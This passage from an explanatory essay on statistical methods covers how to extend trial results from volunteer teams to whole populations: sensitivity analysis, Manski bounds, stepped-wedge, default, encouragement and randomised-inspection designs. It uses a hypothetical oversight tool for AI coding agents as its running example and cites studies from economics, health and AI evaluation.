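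A sensitivity analysis uses this formula in reverse to find how strong a missing trait's influence must be to overturn a conclusion. With an imbalance of 0.5, commitment would have to add 4.9 prevented incidents per 1,000 tasks to the tool's effect to reduce the estimate of −2.45 to zero. The tool would then have to increase incidents in teams without committed managers, which is possible but would be surprising. A purchasing decision may be easier to overturn. If the tool is worth buying only when it prevents at least 1.5 incidents per 1,000 tasks, a strength of 1.9 would be enough to change the decision.

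Measured traits help us judge whether such figures are plausible. The reviewer has a strength of 0.75 and an imbalance of 0.6, so leaving it out would cause an error of 0.45. A missing trait would have to matter about five times as much as the reviewer to cancel the effect, but only about twice as much to make the tool a bad purchase.

*Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (Huang, 2022) applies a similar method to a US job training programme whose researchers had worried about participants' motivation but could not measure it. It uses data from 636 women in Omaha to predict the programme's effect on earnings at 15 other sites, where a randomised trial had measured that effect.

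| Estimate | Effect on earnings |
|---|---|
| Omaha, unadjusted | $1,110 |
| Omaha, weighted to match the other sites | $1,360 |
| Other 15 sites, measured | $1,250 |

Huang calculated that errors in the weights would have to account for 41% of the variation in both the ideal weights and individuals' gains to reduce the weighted estimate to zero. A missing trait would need to be more than twice as influential as race, the most influential trait she had measured. She concluded that the estimate was robust, and the true effect was well above zero. But weighting did little to improve accuracy, since it replaced an error of $140 in one direction with one of $110 in the other.

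Huang's calculation concerns the size of an estimate and leaves out chance, and accounting for chance can make a finding more fragile. *Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies* (2025) combines groups of participants from ECHO, a US research programme on children's health. It found its estimate robust against being reduced to zero by a missing trait, but a trait 2.35 times as strong as the mother's education would have been enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

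These comparisons cannot rule out a missing trait with a much stronger effect than any the researchers measured. For AI safety tools, easily recorded traits, such as a team's size, may well matter less than how its managers respond to alerts. When Asiaee and colleagues simulated data with a known missing trait and set the assumed limit on its strength too low, their range for the error never contained the true error.

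### Bounds that assume almost nothing

The economist Charles Manski developed a more cautious approach, which is to report every value of an effect that the data allow and then show how each added assumption narrows the range. It needs an outcome with a minimum and a maximum, such as a team's chance of having any serious incident in a year. Suppose 10% of teams volunteer and the tool lowers their chance by 20 percentage points. In the other 90%, it could in principle lower the chance by 100 points or raise it by 100, so the population effect lies between

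0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × (−100) = −92 and 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 100 = +88

Nearly all of this width comes from teams that nobody has studied, so a larger trial would hardly reduce it. The table adds information one step at a time.

| Added information or assumption | Range of the population effect, in points | How defensible it is |
|---|---|---|
| None | −92 to +88 | Follows from the trial alone |
| 60% of the other teams have a serious incident without the tool | −56 to +34 | Strong, if those teams record incidents reliably |
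| The tool does not raise the other teams' average risk | −56 to −2 | Weaker, since false alarms can distract staff and trust in the tool can make them careless |
| The other teams also gain no more than the volunteers | −20 to −2 | Reasonable if teams adopt because they expect to gain and can judge this well |

The last assumption is the most useful and the easiest to get wrong. If the volunteers are careful teams with few incidents left to prevent, the other teams may gain at least as much. Assuming instead that they do would make the range −56 to −20. Assuming that all teams gain equally gives a single figure, −20, but ignores the question of how the other teams' gains differ from the volunteers'.

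Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, apply this approach to differences between whole sites. They use trials of small loans in six countries to predict the loans' effect in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Six countries allow only five independent comparisons, which are too few to estimate the nine terms in the model of how lending conditions change the effect, and testing more borrowers in each country does not add comparisons.

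The simplest example from Boyarsky and colleagues has two sites and can be adapted to safety tools. Suppose one company has neither coaching nor committed managers, another has both, and trials find that the tool prevents 1.2 more incidents in the second company than in the first. An analyst cannot tell from these trials how much coaching would add by itself. If the analyst assumes that neither factor can change the effect by more than 1 incident in either direction, and that the two contributions add up, coaching must account for between 0.2 and 1 of the 1.2. Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding such restrictions one at a time and reporting how each changes the range. The same restriction can narrow the range a lot for one country and leave it wide for another.

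### Tests against known answers

Programmes with separate trials at many sites allow a direct test of adjustment. If measured traits explain why effects differ, then giving every site the same mix of people should make the effects similar. Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Is it who you are or where you are?*, using US welfare-to-work trials that covered 69,399 people at 59 sites. They adjusted for 23 traits, including earlier earnings, number of children and whether participants had finished high school. By one measure, differences in these traits explained only about 10% of the variation in effects between sites. Lu and colleagues think features of the sites probably mattered more.

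*Beyond Reweighting* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from 680 studies at 65 sites. Adjusting for measured traits was often not enough, and worst-case bounds contained the true effects but were too wide to be much use. But on a suitable standardised scale, the measured differences between sites often gave an upper limit for the unmeasured ones. Researchers can use that limit to set narrower bounds without assuming that the adjustment accounts for every difference.

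Forecasts from Opower's first ten sites failed in the same way, even though they used detailed household records. These results are discouraging for AI safety tools, because the target population is organisations, and an analyst with data on only a dozen volunteer organisations is unlikely to be able to separate the effects of coaching, management and security policy. Job training and household energy use are very different from agent oversight, but no comparable set of trials exists for oversight tools.

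An analyst without many sites can at least run a placebo test, as Steventon, Grieve and Bardsley (2015) did in *An Approach to Assess Generalizability in Comparative Effectiveness Research*. They used an English trial of telehealth (monitoring patients at home) with 3,230 adults. They matched the trial's control group with non-participants who also received usual care, using 65 characteristics from medical records, and then compared the two groups' outcomes. Neither group had telehealth, so a remaining difference would point to an unmeasured trait or to an effect of being in the trial.

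The same test would work for volunteer teams still waiting for the oversight tool. Weighting them to match the other teams' share of reviewers should raise their average from 4 incidents per 1,000 tasks to about 10, the other teams' average. If it rises only to 6, the groups differ in something besides their share of reviewers. Passing the test would be only partly reassuring, because two groups with the same incident rate without the tool could still respond differently to it.

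### Corrections for AI evaluations

Researchers have begun to use these methods to correct ratings of AI systems. Developers often pay people to judge whether a system's answers are helpful or harmful, but these raters may differ from the system's users and may skip the most disturbing material. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) combines human ratings with ratings from language models prompted to answer as people with particular characteristics. The method predicts human ratings for the target population and reweights the existing ratings to correct the remaining errors.

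Guerdan and colleagues deliberately made samples unrepresentative in several ways to create test cases with known answers. The table shows how often a nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true average rating across all these conditions.

| Method | Helpfulness, with simulated human ratings | Harmfulness, with real human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the available ratings | 0% | 0% |
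| RePPI, a recent method that assumes a representative sample | 66% | 40% |
| New doubly robust method | 93% | 86% |

The new method was much better than the alternatives, though on real ratings its intervals still missed the true value about three times as often as they should. Weighting alone had an average error of 25.5 points on the 100-point helpfulness scale, compared with 1.3 for the plain average. Conversations differ in so many ways that the weights become extreme, so a few ratings can dominate the result.

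The method assumes that raters with the same recorded characteristics would judge an answer the same way in both populations. The researchers built their tests to satisfy this assumption, at least approximately, so the high success rates do not show what happens when it fails. The assumption could fail if volunteers who test a medical chatbot forgive mistakes that patients of the same age and education would find alarming.

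## Study designs that reach teams that would not volunteer

Adjusting volunteers' results requires an assumption about teams nobody has seen using the tool. A study can replace some of that guesswork with data by getting the tool into teams that would not have asked for it. Several designs do this, and they differ in how much cooperation they need.

### Drawing sites at random

In the most demanding design, researchers choose the sites at random. Suppose they randomly select 50 of the 1,000 invented teams, persuade all 50 to take part, and then randomly choose 25 of them to get the tool first. Apart from chance error, the study's estimate will match the population effect of −2.45 incidents per 1,000 tasks.

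The researchers must work with whichever teams they draw, including distant and disorganised ones, which is expensive. The design fails when teams refuse, as most of the US job training sites did when researchers approached them. The result is less uncertain when a larger share of teams agrees. Suppose the tool prevents between 0 and 5 incidents per 1,000 tasks in any group of teams. If 80% of the sampled teams agree and the tool prevents 2.4 in them, the population figure lies between 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92 and 1.92 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.92. With 10% volunteers and an effect of 2, the range is 0.2 to 4.7. Persuading reluctant teams can therefore be more useful than recruiting extra willing ones.

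*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines, several of them about who is in a trial and where it takes place. Researchers should define the target population separately from the sample, report how closely the two match (overall and in each trial group), and state where the findings should not be applied. They should also describe the setting, including supervision, technical infrastructure and timing. A trial made up entirely of volunteers can meet these guidelines, because they require description, not random sampling.

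The guidelines define a population by people's expertise and familiarity with AI. A trial of an oversight tool would also need to describe organisations, for example by stating whether they have a dedicated reviewer. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

### Staggered rollout in random order

A company that controls all its teams can give every team the tool and draw lots only for the order in which they get it. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial.

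| Teams | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | Waiting | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Second wave | Waiting | Waiting | Tool | Tool |
| Third wave | Waiting | Waiting | Waiting | Tool |

The analyst compares teams with and without the tool in the same quarter. If coding agents improve during the year, incidents fall in every wave, so the analyst does not mistake that decline for an effect of the tool. Only the middle two quarters allow this comparison. *Randomization inference for stepped-wedge designs with noncompliance* (2025) explains that data from before the first step or after the last cannot show a causal effect without further assumptions.

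The design estimates the average effect across the whole company, including teams that would have declined, though the company itself has still volunteered. It adds little to the cost of a rollout the company was already planning, but managers must keep to the randomly drawn order even when a department is keen to go first. In Michigan's infection programme, every hospital team wanted to choose its own start date. The comparison also weakens if waiting teams change their habits early, as English intensive care units may have done.

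If the order in which teams got the tool was not random, analysts can at least specify the stepped-wedge trial they would have liked to run and imitate it, as *Emulating Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials to Evaluate Health Policies and Interventions* (2026) proposes. This makes the assumptions explicit but does not remove the difference between teams that asked to go first and teams that held back.

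Randomising groups rather than individual patients suits tools that change how staff work. A surgeon who uses AI for some patients may treat the others differently too, so *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) recommends randomising by surgeon or hospital. *ClinGuard* (2026) describes a planned stepped-wedge trial at Duke Health of a platform that checks AI agents arranging hospital discharges. Each hospital unit would begin in shadow mode, and later a person would approve every action that affects anyone outside.

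### Switching the tool on by default

An organisation can also install the tool for a random group of teams and let them remove it. This reaches teams that would never have asked for the tool but do not object to it.

*Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2020) reports a large test of this idea by an electricity utility in Sacramento, California. The utility invited one random group of households to join a plan that charged much more for electricity between 4 and 7 p.m. on twelve summer days a year. It enrolled another group automatically but let them leave. A third group stayed on the standard plan. About 20% of invited households joined, while over 95% of automatically enrolled households initially stayed.

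| Households | Approximate share | Reduction in hourly use at peak times on the expensive days |
|---|---|---|
| Would join if invited | 20% | 0.658 kWh |
| Would stay if enrolled, but not join | Over 70% | 0.242 kWh |
| Would leave | Under 5% | Not measured |

The invitation cut use by an average of 0.129 kWh across all households that received it, and automatic enrolment cut it by an average of 0.305 kWh across all households enrolled. The difference of 0.176 kWh comes from the passive households in the middle row, so dividing it by their share gives their average response. A planner who expected everyone to respond like the volunteers would have forecast more than twice the actual reduction. The gap between volunteers and passive households narrowed in the second summer, as the volunteers' response weakened and the passive households' response grew.

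A default is easy to set, but it may harm some people who never looked at what they were given. In Sacramento, households' choices had little to do with whether the plan would save them money, and Fowlie and colleagues think inattention best explains this.

A team can keep a tool without using it. In a US trial that ordered palliative care consultations by default for seriously ill hospital patients, 43.9% of patients had one, compared with 16.6% under usual care, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute. Length of stay hardly differed. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial of 562 patients selected by an algorithm. Default orders raised the share of patients who had a consultation from 8% to 44%, so most still went without. A monitor that is on by default could likewise produce alerts that nobody reads.

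### Encouraging a random half

Randomised encouragement needs the least cooperation, because every team can still adopt or ignore the tool. Suppose the vendor randomly splits the 1,000 hypothetical teams into two groups of 500 and offers one group help with installation.

| | Without the offer | With the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that adopt | 10% | 40% |
| Incidents per 1,000 tasks, all teams | 9.2 | 8.45 |

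The calculation divides the difference in incidents by the difference in adoption:

(8.45 − 9.2) / (0.40 − 0.10) = −0.75 / 0.30 = −2.5

In both groups, 10% of teams would adopt the tool anyway and 60% would decline it even with help. These teams have the same incident rates in both groups, so the difference of 0.75 incidents per 1,000 tasks comes entirely from the 30% of teams that adopt only when encouraged. Among those teams, the tool prevents 2.5 incidents per 1,000 tasks (0.75 / 0.30). Economists call these teams compliers and the result a local average treatment effect.

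The figure of −2.5 is not the effect for the whole population. In the invented case, the 60% of teams that decline either way would also gain 2.5, but we cannot tell that from these data. Some of those teams would accept a stronger offer.

For the calculation to be valid, chance must decide who gets the offer, and one team's use of the tool must not affect another team's incidents. The offer must not lead any team to refuse a tool it would otherwise have adopted. Above all, the offer must affect incidents only by changing whether teams adopt the tool, a condition called the exclusion restriction.

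Help with installation could easily break that condition. Suppose the vendor's engineers also advise teams to restrict what their agents can do, and this advice alone prevents an average of 0.15 incidents per 1,000 tasks across the group with the offer. The difference becomes −0.90 and the estimate becomes −3.0. Dividing by 0.30 has turned an error of 0.15 into an error of 0.5. Help that makes the tool work better for teams that would have adopted it anyway causes a similar error. A discount is therefore less likely to bias the estimate than help with installation.

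Researchers can test whether encouragement itself changes outcomes by encouraging some teams before letting them have the tool. Fowlie and colleagues used such a group of households to put an upper limit on how much the encouragement alone could have changed electricity use, and their findings held up.

The same calculation works when access to a tool is assigned at random and staff choose whether to use it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports such an experiment with customer service staff at Alibaba. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) applies the calculation to a tool that a government assigned to health facilities at random. The paper estimates that the tool reduced unmet demand for medicines by 37% among facilities that followed its recommendations because they were assigned the tool. That estimate would be too high if the assigned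 facilities also received more attention from officials.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends treating the effect of assignment as the main result and the effect of use as a check. For the vendor's experiment, the main result would be −0.75, which is also the right figure for deciding whether offering help is worth the cost.

### Requiring the tool in a random third

None of these offers reaches teams that always decline. An organisation with enough authority can reach them by dividing its teams at random into three groups: one without the tool, one free to choose and one that must use it.

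| Group | Teams using the tool | Incidents per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0% | 9.4 |
| Free choice | 10% | 9.2 |
| Required | 100% | 6.95 |

The effect on volunteers is the difference in results between the free-choice and no-tool groups, divided by the share of teams that volunteer, which gives −0.2 / 0.1 = −2. The effect on everyone else is the difference between the required-use and free-choice groups, divided by the share that doesn't volunteer, which gives −2.25 / 0.9 = −2.5.

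*Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) used this design with about 4,500 pawnshop customers in Mexico City. Customers normally repaid whenever they liked within three months, and 44% lost their pawned valuables. The alternative was a plan with monthly instalments and a small fee for paying late. Of the customers given a choice, 11% picked the plan. Yet requiring it cut borrowing costs by 19% on average, and customers who would not have chosen it saved at least as much as the average. Borrowers had estimated their chance of repaying at 92% on average, so many may have thought they didn't need the plan. A team that underestimates how often its agents fail could decline a monitor for the same reason.

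Requiring teams to use a tool reduces goodwill. The method also assumes that the tool works equally well whether a team chose it or had to use it, which may be false if staff who resent the requirement dismiss every alert.

### Inspections that nobody requested

Government inspectors can inspect workplaces that have not volunteered. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 that the regulator had not chosen. Each comparison firm was in the same industry and region as the inspected firm it was matched with, and all the firms had a single site and at least ten employees.

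Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26% relative to the comparison firms. The published confidence intervals appear to be on a logarithmic scale. As percentages, they run from about 2% to 16% for injuries and from 8% to 40% for costs. The researchers found no sign of harm to employment, sales or firms' survival. Levine (2012) told Congress, in testimony under the same title, that the fall in injuries lasted at least five years.

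The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than the firms' own safety logs. Inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, so counting from the logs could have introduced detection bias.

The inspected firms were chosen at random, but the researchers did not know which other firms had been in the draw, so they had to match comparison firms themselves. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the causal evidence as moderate, though the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections.

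A later study of federal inspections used a complete lottery of 13,251 workplaces. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years. Inspectors visited only 80% of the chosen workplaces, so the estimated effect of an inspection was about 4%. The result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), and inspectors later visited 24% of the comparison workplaces, which would hide part of any benefit. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate a 9% reduction over five years. They also calculate that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where it expected inspections to help most. Volunteers' results alone could not have identified those workplaces.

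Levine contrasted this evidence with figures from a voluntary federal programme, whose members have injury rates far below their industries' averages. A low injury rate is a condition of membership, so the members would look safe even if the programme did nothing. Members' improvement before joining is also weak evidence, because if 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods and only those whose injuries happen to fall can join, every new member will have improved.

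These studies measure the effect of an inspection, not of any particular tool. A regulator of AI systems could use the same method by choosing at random which companies' monitoring to audit, if it had the legal power to do so.

### Measuring how much teams want the tool

Selective trials keep participation voluntary but record how keen each participant is. The economists Sylvain Chassang, Gerard Padró i Miquel and Erik Snowberg proposed them in 2012. According to *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026), participants choose from a menu of lotteries with different prices and chances of getting the treatment.

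The vendor could offer each team a choice of three lotteries for the tool, with a 20% chance of winning for free, a 50% chance for $500 or an 80% chance for $2,000. Keener teams will tend to pay for better odds. Because chance decides who wins within each lottery, the vendor can compare its winners with its losers and estimate the tool's effect at each level of keenness. If the tool prevents 3 incidents per 1,000 tasks in the keenest teams, 2 in the middle group and 1 in the least keen, teams that refused every lottery probably have little to gain. If it prevents the same number in all three groups, keenness matters less to how well the tool works.

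That last step is still an extrapolation, since teams that refused everything supply no data. Keen teams may also use the tool more diligently, and the three economists wanted their design to help separate the effect of that diligence from the effect of the treatment itself.

Other researchers have used a related method to study water filters. People state the most they would pay for a filter, and a price is then drawn at random. They buy if the price is below their limit, so among people with the same limit, chance decides who gets a filter. If METR had similarly recorded the least pay each developer would accept to take part, it might have learned whether its second trial was losing those who expected the most from AI.

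### Rare incidents need many tasks

The most serious incidents are rare, which makes all these designs expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, a trial needs roughly

tasks per group = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of tasks with an incident in the two groups.

| Comparison | Incidents per 1,000 tasks | Tasks needed per group |
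|---|---|---|
| Every team has the tool, or none does | 6.95 and 9.4 | 21,000 |
| With and without the offer of help | 8.45 and 9.2 | 246,000 |
| A tool that halves a one-in-100,000 disaster | 0.005 and 0.01 | 4.7 million |
| Near misses, if ten times as common as incidents | 69.5 and 94 | 2,100 |

These figures treat tasks as independent. If each team contributes 1,000 tasks and the correlation between tasks in the same team is only 0.001, the required sample sizes double. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI, which raises the sample sizes by another 70%. The encouragement trial would then need about 840,000 tasks per group, too many for a pilot with a dozen teams. With 500 teams running 1,000 tasks a month each, it would take roughly two months, or longer because extra tasks from the same teams add less information.

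Counting near misses, such as a dangerous command that a permission setting happened to block, makes a much smaller trial possible. Duke's planned trial includes them among its outcomes. But the last row of the table depends on the tool reducing near misses and serious incidents by the same proportion. At Penda Health, clinicians with the AI tool made fewer errors, but their patients' health did not clearly change. Near misses are better evidence if, in earlier records, teams with more of them also had more serious incidents.

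### Tools that change before the trial ends

A vendor may replace the AI model inside its tool several times during a year-long trial. *Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers to fix the version, which makes the result easier to interpret but may mean testing a product that nobody will buy afterwards. Researchers can instead test the tool with the updates customers receive. Random assignment still makes the groups comparable, and the result is an average over the versions in use.

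Data from an earlier trial can also help evaluate a new version of a tool. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes reusing results from patients for whom the old and new models give the same output, so that the new trial can be smaller. If two versions of a monitor agree on 90% of recorded tasks, much of the earlier trial may still be informative. This works only if staff would respond to the alerts as before and the coding agents have not changed too much.

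### Withholding a safety tool

Refusing some teams a tool that could prevent harm may be unethical. This objection is weakest when nobody knows whether the tool works, because false alarms or misplaced trust could make it harmful. It is also weak when the vendor cannot supply everyone at once, since some teams have to wait anyway and a lottery is arguably fairer than serving the best-connected customers first.

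A staggered rollout eventually gives every team the tool. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026) proposes one as a fallback if operational requirements limit randomisation, partly because the people involved may see it as fairer. In an ordinary trial, researchers can offer the comparison group the tool afterwards, as *Principles and Guidelines* suggests. They can also set rules in advance for stopping the trial early, and watch for harm while it runs. Korom and colleagues report that during Penda's first study, staff rapidly reviewed any case in which a patient had an adverse event.

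Once there is strong evidence that a tool prevents severe harm, making some teams wait even a few months for it is hard to defend. The vendor can still randomise which teams get a discount or a reminder, because every team is allowed to install the tool from the first day.
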